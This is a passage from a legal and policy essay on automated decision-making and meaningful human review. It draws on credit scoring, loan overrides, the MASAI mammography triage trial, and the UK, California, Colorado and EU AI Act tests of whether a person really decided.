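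A legislature can give agencies the legal basis that KSV1870 lacked. Germany's old law on scoring regulated the use of scores but not their calculation, so the Wiesbaden court doubted that it authorised SCHUFA's work. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, is meant to fill that gap. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, supported the aim but objected to the February draft, partly because it banned the use of applicants' addresses without exception. The old law had allowed agencies to use addresses alongside other data if they told the person first. If the new provision holds up under EU law, classing a score as a decision will no longer threaten the agency's business and will mainly determine what the applicant can ask for.

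The word "solely" is also becoming less important in lending. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from the same date, lets a borrower ask the lender for human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision, whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid the duty by showing that an officer also looked at the file. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to reword Article 22 would keep "solely" but let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This change would help lenders more than credit agencies.

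### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must give reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, the lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. It must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score does not satisfy Regulation B.

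The official commentary on Regulation B covers the referral band. If a lender refuses someone on the score alone, the reasons it gives must relate to the factors in the scoring system, such as a short credit history. If the score falls into a "gray band" and an officer then refuses the loan after her own assessment, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment. The lender therefore has to know what each contributed, but it doesn't have to establish which one determined the refusal.

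The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on an agency's report to name the agency and disclose the score it used, with the key factors that lowered it. The lender must also tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. SCHUFA told OQ much the same. This leaves less unexplained in the United States, because the applicant can demand reasons from the lender. Genicot points out that American agencies must also give people their scores on request, with the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone will use the scores.

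Under US law, the applicant doesn't have to argue about whether a lender drew strongly on the score. But she can't learn from a reason such as "too many recent enquiries" how many would have been acceptable, or whether fewer would have changed the result. Neither law gives her a general right to have a person reconsider the application. US law is better for finding out why a lender refused, but Article 22, when it applies, offers more to someone who wants the refusal changed.

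### Whether loan officers' overrides help

A right to human review is worth more if reviewers make good exceptions. Banks call an exception a low-side override when an officer approves an applicant whose score is below the cut-off, and a high-side override when an officer refuses an applicant whose score is above it.

A bank can check its low-side overrides because it sees whether the loans are repaid. Take again a bank that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 10%. Applicants just below its cut-off usually default 14% of the time. Officers choose 200 of them to approve, and 16 (8%) default. The bank makes $40,000 on these loans, but would have lost $80,000 on 200 typical applicants from the same group. Its officers evidently noticed something that the score left out.

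High-side overrides leave no such record. The South African experiment with random approvals gave rare evidence of what is lost when officers refuse applicants, and suggested that the officers had been too strict. But that lender charged very high interest, so it could profit from borrowers whom an ordinary bank would be right to refuse.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unequal Uncertainty*, stating that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. They cite a study by Angelova and colleagues of judges' bail decisions. Judges have different information from loan officers and face different consequences for a mistake, so the finding gives banks reason for caution but doesn't show how well lenders' overrides work. The Colombian trial doesn't show this either, because it was not designed to assess overrides. Both sides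 are more confident about whether loan officers improve on a modern scoring model than the field evidence justifies.

### Flagging or withholding uncertain predictions

A bank could try to direct its officers' attention to the applications where the model is least reliable. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Under selective abstention, the software withholds an uncertain prediction and the officer decides without it. Under selective friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain. Abstention resembles the remedy that McLaughlin and Spiess proposed for people who fear blame for contradicting a tool.

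Both methods need a measure of uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy. If p is the predicted probability that an applicant will default, then:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 when the model is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. The software flags or withholds a prediction if H is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would do so when p is between about 32% and 68%.

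This suits a model that sorts people into those more likely to default and those more likely to repay, as in the article's hypothetical case, but it would suit many banks badly. If a bank breaks even at a 10% risk of default, its closest decisions are those near 10%, where H is only 0.47, so the software would flag none of them. It would instead flag applicants with a 50% risk, whom the bank would refuse without hesitation. Such a bank would do better to flag applicants near its own cut-off, or those for whom the model has too little data to give a reliable estimate.

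Sargeant and colleagues are mainly concerned with who gets flagged. Lenders have historically excluded some groups, so their records contain less information about those groups' members, and the model tends to be less certain about them. Abstention would send these applicants to unaided officers more often, while others got a faster and more consistent process. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but a bank would have trouble showing that it needed to withhold predictions if it could recalibrate the model or use a flag instead. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that friction is legally safer, because every applicant goes through the same process and the officer keeps the information.

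They treat the separate process as a disadvantage in itself. It can be one if it means weeks of delay, but less clearly so when the alternative is automatic refusal. An applicant with a new and better-paid job may need an officer to look at her file, and she would probably accept a wait for that. Whether manual review harms a group depends largely on what officers do with the files.

The effect of friction also depends on how the loan officer responds. If she ignores the flag and accepts an uncertain prediction of default, the warning has achieved nothing. She may also treat the flag as a reason to refuse someone whom the model rated a good risk. Sargeant and colleagues regard this as the most troubling outcome, since flags would fall more often on groups that lenders already treat badly, and an officer could use a flag to justify a prejudiced refusal. Such a refusal would also be a high-side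 override, and banks never see the mistakes they make in those.

The article is a legal analysis with hypothetical cases, so it cannot show how often officers would react either way. A bank could find out by randomly switching the flag on and off for uncertain applications and comparing the groups' approval rates. If flagged applicants who were predicted to repay were approved less often than similar unflagged applicants, the bank could keep the flag only on predictions of default, where an officer's second look can only help the applicant.

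## Sorting cases before a person sees them

A flag on a screen directs a loan officer's attention to a file she already has. Software can affect her attention much more by selecting which files she gets, ordering them, and setting how much time each one receives. She may judge every case she sees carefully, and reject the software's advice whenever she should, while the bank refuses applicants whose files never reach her.

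### Triage, filtering and ranking

Triage sorts cases into groups that get different amounts or kinds of attention. Filtering removes cases so that nobody considers them, and ranking orders cases, usually so that staff can start with the most urgent or promising. *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists triage and decision support as separate roles for AI. One difference is that a triage score may go straight to a queue without anyone having a chance to reject it.

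Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job. Software removes 150 applicants who lack a required licence and ranks the other 250. A recruiter reads down the list and stops after 60 applications, when she has found ten people worth interviewing. Her manager interviews the ten and hires one. Nobody at the company reads the remaining 340 applications.

Filtering is a decision about everyone it removes, because they are rejected unless somebody goes looking for them. Ranking is also a decision about the people below the point where the reader stops. If the recruiter had read all 250 files before choosing anyone, the order would have been mostly a convenience. But she stopped at 60, so the applicant ranked 61st lost her chance because of her rank. In a week with weaker applicants, the recruiter might have read as far as number 120, and the same rank would not have excluded anyone.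 The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI also consider when ranking is only a preparatory task.

Triage is harder to classify because everyone still gets some attention. It amounts to a decision about a person if fuller attention would have changed her result. An organisation can rarely know this about one person, but it can find out about a group by comparing results with and without triage.

Sorting can bring a case extra attention, which a patient may want from a second doctor but a benefit claimant doesn't want from an investigator. SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, produced risk reports that singled people out. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), a court found that submitting such a report significantly affected the person, although it had no legal effect. The court left open whether this was an automated decision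 under the GDPR. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, discusses a British tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, and argues that existing legal definitions are poorly suited to systems that take over part of a decision. An official who opens a file marked high-risk may start out suspicious, so the sorting can influence her judgement as well as her workload.

### Why the final choice is the wrong place to look

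Binns and Veale (2021) call processes of this kind multi-stage profiling. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, they analysed how Article 22 of the GDPR applies when software and people handle different stages, and found five complications. The employer's 400 applications can illustrate all five.

An organisation may involve people adequately in general and still leave some cases entirely to software. The employer can truthfully report that a recruiter chose every interviewee and a manager chose whom to hire, even though neither of them considered 340 of the applicants. It is also unclear whether the decision was the removal of the 150, the ranking, the point at which the recruiter stopped, or the manager's choice.

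Binns and Veale also ask whether a step is significant because of its possible effects on a person or only because of its actual effects. The ranking helped the applicant placed first and harmed the one placed 61st. If possible effects count, the employer owes safeguards to everyone it ranks, but if only actual effects count, it can't tell which applicants the law protects until the recruiter has stopped reading.

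The remaining two complications explain why examining the last step is not enough. Automation early in a process can rule out a result that a person might have chosen later, as when the manager would have hired someone the software had removed. And a law that concentrates on the last step draws attention away from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, considers this perhaps the most significant problem, because the earlier steps arrange the options for whoever makes the final choice. An auditor who studied the ten interviews might correctly find that the manager was fair, thorough and willing to disagree with the software, even though the best applicant could have been number 61, who was never interviewed.

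Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, find nothing in the article's wording that limits it to the last decision in a process, although many lawyers have assumed that limit. They would count recommendations and other steps that lead to a particular outcome as decisions too. They acknowledge the objection that such a broad reading makes the word "solely" redundant. A narrower reading would count an early step only if it settles the outcome. The removal of the 150 applicants would then be a decision, while a score that the recruiter could weigh and reject would not. The SCHUFA judgment later took roughly this approach to credit scores, but Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic processes.

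Kalev and Vranjanin, in *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*, argue instead that a simple filter only executes a decision a person has already made. In their example, a hiring manager advertises a job that requires three years' experience and has software remove everyone with less. They say the manager made the decision when she set the requirement, so Article 22 should not apply. They would treat a rating tool differently, because it has room to make its own assessment of applicants. Saxony's data protection authority is stricter and classes the automated filtering of job applicants as automated decision-making even when people set the criteria in advance.

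The manager is responsible for her rule, like a bank manager who sets a cut-off, and advertising the rule lets applicants check it against their own careers. But even a simple rule can require judgement. Software that reads CVs has to work out whether two years of full-time work and two of part-time work add up to three. If it undercounts, it screens out an applicant who met the requirement, and the manager who supposedly decided her case would have disagreed with the result.

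### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial, in which radiologists with AI support found more breast cancers from 44% fewer readings, was also a large test of triage. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer randomly assigned women due for ordinary screening to the usual double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

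At least one radiologist read every scan, so the system could neither clear a woman nor recall her for further tests. A radiologist who was unsure could also refer a scan to a meeting with a colleague, so even a scan with a low score could get a second opinion. The table shows how the sorting worked for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group, excluding 306 whose scans received no score.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
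|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives results for all 105,915 women analysed. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the group screened with AI support and 109,692 in the group screened without it. They found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Only seven more healthy women in the AI group had to return for tests (772 against 765).

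The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a 12% reduction, from 93 cancers to 82, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening met that standard, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

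Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers found in the AI group by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI support, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, because most were small invasive cancers.

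The triage determined how many radiologists read each scan, but it also influenced their conclusions, because they could see the score while they read. Lång and colleagues say they designed the trial to take advantage of the bias this would introduce. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms in a group where they know cancer is very rare, and miss fewer cases where they know it is common.

There is good evidence that radiologists kept their own judgement when scores were highest. Their instructions in the trial were to recall women in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This was close to a directive, yet Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of these women. No comparable figure exists for low scores. A radiologist who glances at a scan marked 2 and sees nothing wrong may have judged it independently or may have trusted the mark.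 The experiment with British readers gives some reason to worry, because they missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them.

Women with a cancer and a low score are the most exposed to a mistake. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version of Transpara used in the trial gave a score of 10 to only 45% of scans that preceded an interval cancer. The other 55% would have gone to a single reader. A second reader would not have helped most of these women, since Lång and colleagues cite estimates that only 20% to 30% of interval cancers look highly suspicious on the earlier scan. The study also found that a newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. An update can therefore change which women get two readers, even if no doctor chose the change.

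MASAI tested the triage together with marks that highlighted suspicious spots on higher-scoring scans, so its results don't show how safe the triage would be alone. The trial also used one AI system and one reading centre, where most radiologists were experienced. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Lund University notes that a woman who attends will notice no difference, which also means she can't tell whether one doctor or two looked at her scan.

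### Who carries the errors among 1,000 loan applicants

In MASAI, a person reviewed every case, but lenders often let software decide some cases alone. Suppose a bank's software rejects 300 of 1,000 loan applications, approves 500 and refers 200 to staff, who approve 120 and refuse 80. The figures below are invented and include how the refused applicants would have behaved, which no real bank could know.

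| Result | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 500 | 485 | 15 |
| Software rejects | 300 | 225 | 75 |
| Staff approve | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Staff refuse | 80 | 66 | 14 |

Staff considered 20% of the applications, so they can have changed at most 20% of the outcomes, and may have changed fewer. If a single cut-off would have given the same answer as the staff in 160 of the 200 referred cases, the staff changed 40 outcomes, or 4% of the total, even if they judged all 200 cases properly.

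The 21 defaults cost the bank $189,000, at $9,000 each as in the earlier examples, and every default appears in its accounts. The defaults also hurt the borrowers, 15 of whom had not spoken to anyone at the bank before getting their loans. The opposite error harms the 291 people who would have repaid but got no loan. The software rejected 225 of them (77%), so an auditor who reviewed only staff decisions could find at most the other 66.

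The bank acted reasonably in refusing the 300 applicants. If it earns $1,000 on each repaid loan, lending to all of them would have lost it $450,000, and it can't tell the 225 who would have repaid from the 75 who would have defaulted. Staff can partly make that distinction in the files they read, since 5% of the people they approved would default, compared with 17.5% of those they refused, but they never read the files of the 225 who would have repaid.

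### Rationing attention without software

Removing the software would not give every applicant a careful review. If the bank's staff had to read all 1,000 applications in the time they now spend on 200, each would get a fifth as much time. If they kept their present pace, most applicants would wait a long time, and some would need the money before anyone read their applications.

Breast screening has the same problem. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists are scarce and read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. Under double reading, they give as much time to a scan that is almost certainly clear as to one with a 1 in 14 chance of cancer. Lång and colleagues assume a rate of 50 scans an hour, at which a second reading of the 30,464 lowest-scoring scans would have taken about 600 hours.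 The first readers had found six cancers in that group.

A sorting tool should therefore be compared with another way of sorting, such as order of arrival. Arrival order favours people who can apply on the first morning, but its mistakes are less likely to fall on the same person every time. An applicant who is late at one bank may be early at the next, whereas if ten banks buy the same score, one gap in her credit record can put her last at all ten. Arrival order also involves no judgement of her. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, whom Davis and Schwemer quote, thinks that deciding about a person ordinarily involves taking a particular attitude or stance towards her. A low rank comes much closer to that than a late place in a queue does.

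Software can also prompt extra review of some cases without reducing the review of others. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's results. If the AI score was above a set level, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. A woman whose scan was mistakenly scored low still got the review she would have had without the AI. The drawback is that radiologists still have to do both initial readings, and reducing that work was much of the purpose of MASAI.

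A bank could do something similar by letting software approve applications but never reject them. Staff would then read 500 files instead of 200. At 20 minutes a file, that would take 100 extra hours, and whether those hours are worth paying for depends on how many good borrowers are among the 300 applicants the software would have rejected. The bank could roughly estimate that number by mixing 30 randomly chosen rejected files into the ordinary pile each month without telling staff which they are. A hospital could likewise give a random sample of low-scoring scans a second reading, though cancers are so rare in that group that radiologists might read thousands of scans before finding one that a colleague had missed.

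## How laws test whether a person really decided

If a bank had staff read every loan application that its software marked for rejection, it would help some good borrowers, but its legal duties might not change. In Britain and California, rules on automated decisions stop applying once a person takes a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act and a new Colorado law depend on what the tool contributes to the outcome, so they can cover a tool even if a person approves every result.

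This difference matters, for example, in a benefits office where a case handler decides who qualifies for housing support. The office first buys software that reads each application and lists the legal provisions and internal guidance that may apply. It later adds a feature that proposes an outcome, such as "refuse: income above the limit". The handler signs every decision both before and after the change.

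### Whether a person took part

Britain inherited the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions but has since rewritten it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them and let them comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can also specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement. Under the ICO's guidance, written for the earlier law, reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider the input data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation.

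California's regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business does this when it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she:

1. knows how to interpret and use the output,
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
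3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that has no such reviewer must notify people before it uses the tool. With some exceptions, it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, and 300 of those it refuses appeal. It needs 300 human reviews if it lets the software decide and hears the appeals, but 10,000 if it stays outside the rules by genuinely involving a person in every case. A lender that chooses the second option therefore has a reason to keep each review as short as possible.

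### Authority, competence, information and time

The authority an organisation gives a reviewer in her job description may mean little in practice. Advisers in Poland's employment offices had the authority to change the software's classifications, but some managers forbade their advisers to do so.

Competence takes more effort, and training doesn't guarantee it. In the Pakistani trial, the planted errors misled many doctors who had been taught to evaluate AI output.

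The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is unusually specific about the information a human reviewer needs. It gives people who suffer an adverse outcome a right to "meaningful human review", but only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The primary evidence requirement matters most, because a handler who reads only the software's summary of an applicant's payslips can't discover that the software misread one.

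Colorado also requires that the reviewer "not default to the system output". This requirement concerns her behavior, while the others mostly concern her position and the information she has. It comes closest to the definition of an advisory use, but it is also the hardest to verify, since a high agreement rate doesn't show whether she checked the cases.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) describes the duty more narrowly on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, writing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This description omits the statute's provisions on primary evidence and its ban on defaulting.

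Neither California's list nor Colorado's mentions time, although a reviewer needs it to do the job properly. If a benefits file takes 12 minutes to read, a handler can read 35 in a seven-hour day. If her office assigns her 140, she has three minutes for each and can't consider the primary evidence in most of them, however well trained she is. A regulator could learn this from the office's staffing figures without questioning any handlers.

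### The EU's exemption and its four conditions

The AI Act lists uses that it classes as high-risk, such as assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits and how creditworthy they are. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements meant to ensure that they are accurate and that people can oversee them. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

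According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider (the company that supplies the system) can use this exemption only if the system meets one of four conditions.

| Condition | Example that qualifies | What would lose the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking files, or labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
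| It improves completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Offering a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies among completed eligibility checks | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| It prepares for an assessment | Fetching legal provisions relevant to a claim | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the case |

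The provider judges whether its own system qualifies, but must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements.

The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The rules for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), so providers have some time to prepare.

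### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

A provider can't make its system exempt by requiring a person to approve the results. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory, or limited to improving work someone has already finished.

What the software produces matters more. General material that supports an assessment can be preparatory, but a system intended to produce "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" plays a decisive role. This treats every recommendation as if it settled the outcome. Under the Commission's strict reading, a chatbot that tells a handler an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers the handler's legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies is high-risk, even though the handler remains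 responsible for the decision.

Providers also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless parts. Suppose one module reports that an applicant earns €1,640 a month and another fetches the provision that sets the income limit at €1,500. Each might be exempt alone. If the provider combines them so that their joint output materially influences the decision, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. It treats AI agents that pass work to one another the same way. The example also shows how hard it is to judge influence. The legal limit leaves the handler no choice, so she would reach the same result if she looked up both figures on paper.

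Profiling rules out the exemption. It means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or economic situation. A tool that predicts which benefit claimants are likely to commit fraud is therefore high-risk, even if it only prepares a file for someone else. Grouping people by age does not necessarily count as profiling. The people profiled can also be the decision-makers. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. The system could meet the condition on past patterns, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters.

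Some exemptions still depend on human review. Software that summarises medical reports for a handler can be exempt partly because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Software that compares completed decisions with earlier ones can be exempt even if it leads someone to replace a decision, provided that person first carries out a proper review, which the Commission takes to mean a meaningful and comprehensive one. British and Californian laws test for the same kind of review, but a provider can't see whether it happens in each office.

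### A test of purpose more than effect

The draft guidelines classify a system by what its provider intends it to do. They do not require anyone to measure how much the system changes decisions, though the phrase "materially influencing" suggests that someone should. Once a system meets one of the four conditions, nobody separately assesses the risk. The college admissions score that had no detectable effect on officers' decisions would almost certainly be high-risk in the EU, because it evaluates applicants. A tool that fetches legal provisions can be exempt even if every handler applies the first one it lists.

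Like the FDA's exemption, this gives the provider an answer before it sells anything. The drawback is that a careful office is treated the same as a careless one.

A system's intended purpose also depends on how its provider presents it. According to the introductory part of the European Commission's draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's examples or sales materials promote those uses. A general-purpose assistant can be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the benefits office itself configures an ordinary assistant to propose outcomes, the office may take on the duties of a provider.

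### What became of Colorado's "substantial factor"

A 2024 Colorado law covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor was substantial if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. That law never took effect. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The new law applies from January 2027.

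Colorado's new test is whether the output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking people, recommending something or constraining the choice. The law firm Ogletree considers this a higher standard than the old one. The main change is that the test now depends on what an output did rather than what it could do, which brings Colorado closer than the EU to testing for actual effect. Colorado's test is still much broader than California's, and CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained about this when it asked Colorado to tighten the test.

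An applicant can't see how much an output affected his case, so the state's draft rules presume that it materially influenced the decision if three conditions are met. In the August version, according to the law firm Seyfarth, the software must have scored or classified the person, the decision-maker must have seen the result or the organisation must have used it to screen what she saw, and the decision must have matched it. The organisation can still show that the output didn't materially influence the decision. The state offered two versions of the rule. The law blog Byte Back (2026) thought the second would make it easier for an organisation to show that its staff had judged independently, and according to Crenshaw, the state chose that version in October.

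Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. This is correct as a point about measurement. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges would probably have made most of the decisions that matched a recommendation even if they had never seen it, yet the presumption would cover them all.

But a presumption, like the one Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted for credit scores, only determines who has to produce evidence. The consequences of a mistaken presumption are also fairly mild. The organisation may still use the tool, but it owes the person an explanation, a chance to correct his data and, where reasonable, a review. Crenshaw also fears that the rule removes the incentive to review cases properly. Yet the October draft lets an organisation rebut the presumption by showing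 an independent review of substantial information, which gives it a reason to conduct one and keep a record.

Under the draft, a consistently applied hard cut-off is also grounds for rebuttal. This makes sense if the cut-off is unrelated to the software, as when an applicant lacks a licence that the job requires. If the provision included cut-offs on the software's own score, it would excuse the bank that refuses everyone below 620, even though that is where the score has the most influence on the result. The Chamber wants to go further and exclude tools that apply thresholds set by people. At the October hearing, the privacy group EPIC pressed for stronger rules.

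People covered by a law may also learn more about who decided. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a notice of an adverse outcome to describe the role of the software and of any human reviewer. In one example, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted as much as the scores from the employees who interviewed her.

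### One benefits tool under four tests

The table applies each test to the benefits office. California's rules cover only certain businesses and don't extend to public benefits, so the California row shows what the result would be if the rules applied to the office.

| Test | Software fetches provisions and the handler decides | Software proposes refusal and the handler studies the file | Software proposes refusal and the handler approves in ten seconds |
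|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Human decision | Human decision | Probably solely automated |
| California | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| EU AI Act | Exempt as preparatory | High-risk | High-risk |
| Colorado | Probably excluded | Presumed influence, which the office may rebut | Covered if the proposal affected the outcome |

The British and Californian tests distinguish the careful handler from the hurried one, which matters most to the applicant, but applying them requires finding out how each handler works. The EU test can be applied from the product's documents, but it treats both handlers alike. Colorado distinguishes them by requiring the office to prove that the handler was careful.

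All four tests are lenient about software that fetches legal provisions, and this may be a mistake. Suppose the software finds the income limit but misses an exception for people who have just lost their home. The handler reads everything on her screen, weighs it properly and still refuses someone who qualifies. The Commission addresses this danger for documents in its visa example, where a filing tool can be exempt only if it doesn't hide any of them. But a tool that fetches relevant law has to leave most of the law out, and its designer decides what counts as relevant.

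### Why the FDA tolerates what the Commission does not

The FDA tolerates software that recommends a single treatment if no other is clinically appropriate and the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation. The European Commission considers a recommendation on a particular case decisive even if the person can check it thoroughly. In the US, a doctor's ability to review the recommendation is a reason to leave the software alone, whereas EU law requires human oversight once the software is classed as high-risk.

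The two regulators are addressing different products. The exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to systems that are high-risk because their use is on the Act's list. The European Commission stresses that it doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk because of the products they belong to. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, falls into this second group if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The maker of a European antibiotic prompt in that group could not claim the exemption by arguing that the prompt only prepares the doctor's decision. Some health care uses are on the list, such as emergency triage and assessing who qualifies for a health service, so the exemption is available for them in principle.

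There is some reason to trust a doctor's review more than a case handler's. A doctor may see within days that a drug isn't working, whereas a handler may never meet the applicant, and someone she wrongly refuses may give up. But the experiments with wrong advice give little reason to think that doctors catch errors reliably. The FDA's tolerance is easiest to defend where a recommendation can be checked quickly and a mistake soon shows. The Commission has the better case for not relying on the reviewer where mistakes stay hidden, as they often do when benefits or loans are refused.

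### Green's critique of human oversight

All these laws rely at some point on people to oversee software. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do this. He examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some stressed that officials could depart from the output, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green found that the research supported none of these approaches, because people tend to follow bad advice, override good advice and gain little from explanations.

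Green also thinks that such policies do harm. They make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the last word. When something goes wrong, the blame shifts to that official from the people who chose the software. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would also have a chance to review the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

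One reply is that reviewers are less passive than Green suggests. Swedish radiologists did not recall most of the women in the trial's highest-risk group, despite instructions that strongly favoured recall, and the Wisconsin judge often departed from the recommendations he saw. They clearly used some judgement of their own, but that doesn't mean they caught mistakes, and the judge was no more accurate with the recommendations than without them. The reply is strongest for tasks in which a person can check an answer quickly.

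People in these processes do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists other roles, such as justifying a decision, slowing a process down and protecting the dignity of the people it affects. An applicant who can explain to a handler why his income was unusually high one month gains something from the conversation even if she turns him down. Green's argument is compatible with this, as long as the law doesn't treat the handler's presence as proof that the software is safe.

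Under Green's proposal, an agency would still have to justify its software even if lawmakers stopped requiring human involvement. This would prevent agencies from automating everything, which critics may also worry about. However, the proposal could keep useful tools from small offices that can't afford to gather evidence, leaving their applicants with overworked handlers who also make mistakes.

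The critique applies most strongly to the British and Californian tests, because under them a reviewer's presence removes protections the applicant would otherwise have. It applies less to the EU's approach, because a high-risk system must meet the law's other requirements whether or not the overseer notices a problem.

A simple test could provide the evidence that Green asks for. The benefits office could give its handlers 200 closed files at their normal pace, with a wrong proposal in 20 of them. If the handlers correct only six of those, and the software is wrong in 5% of live cases, about 35 of every 1,000 applicants will still get the wrong result after review, plus any whose correct proposals the handlers reject. If handlers working without the software get 60 of every 1,000 cases wrong, the office has a good argument for using it. But that argument rests on the software's accuracy,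 so the office could no longer tell applicants that the handler's signature protected them.

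## What persuasive AI does to the line between advice and decision

A test with 200 closed files shows how the benefits office's handlers respond to the software in use that month. Suppose the supplier then installs a language model that produces more persuasive arguments. The handlers have the same training, workload and right to refuse, and the office still calls the software an aid, but the handlers now correct three of the 20 wrong proposals instead of six.

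The argument behind this worry has three premises:

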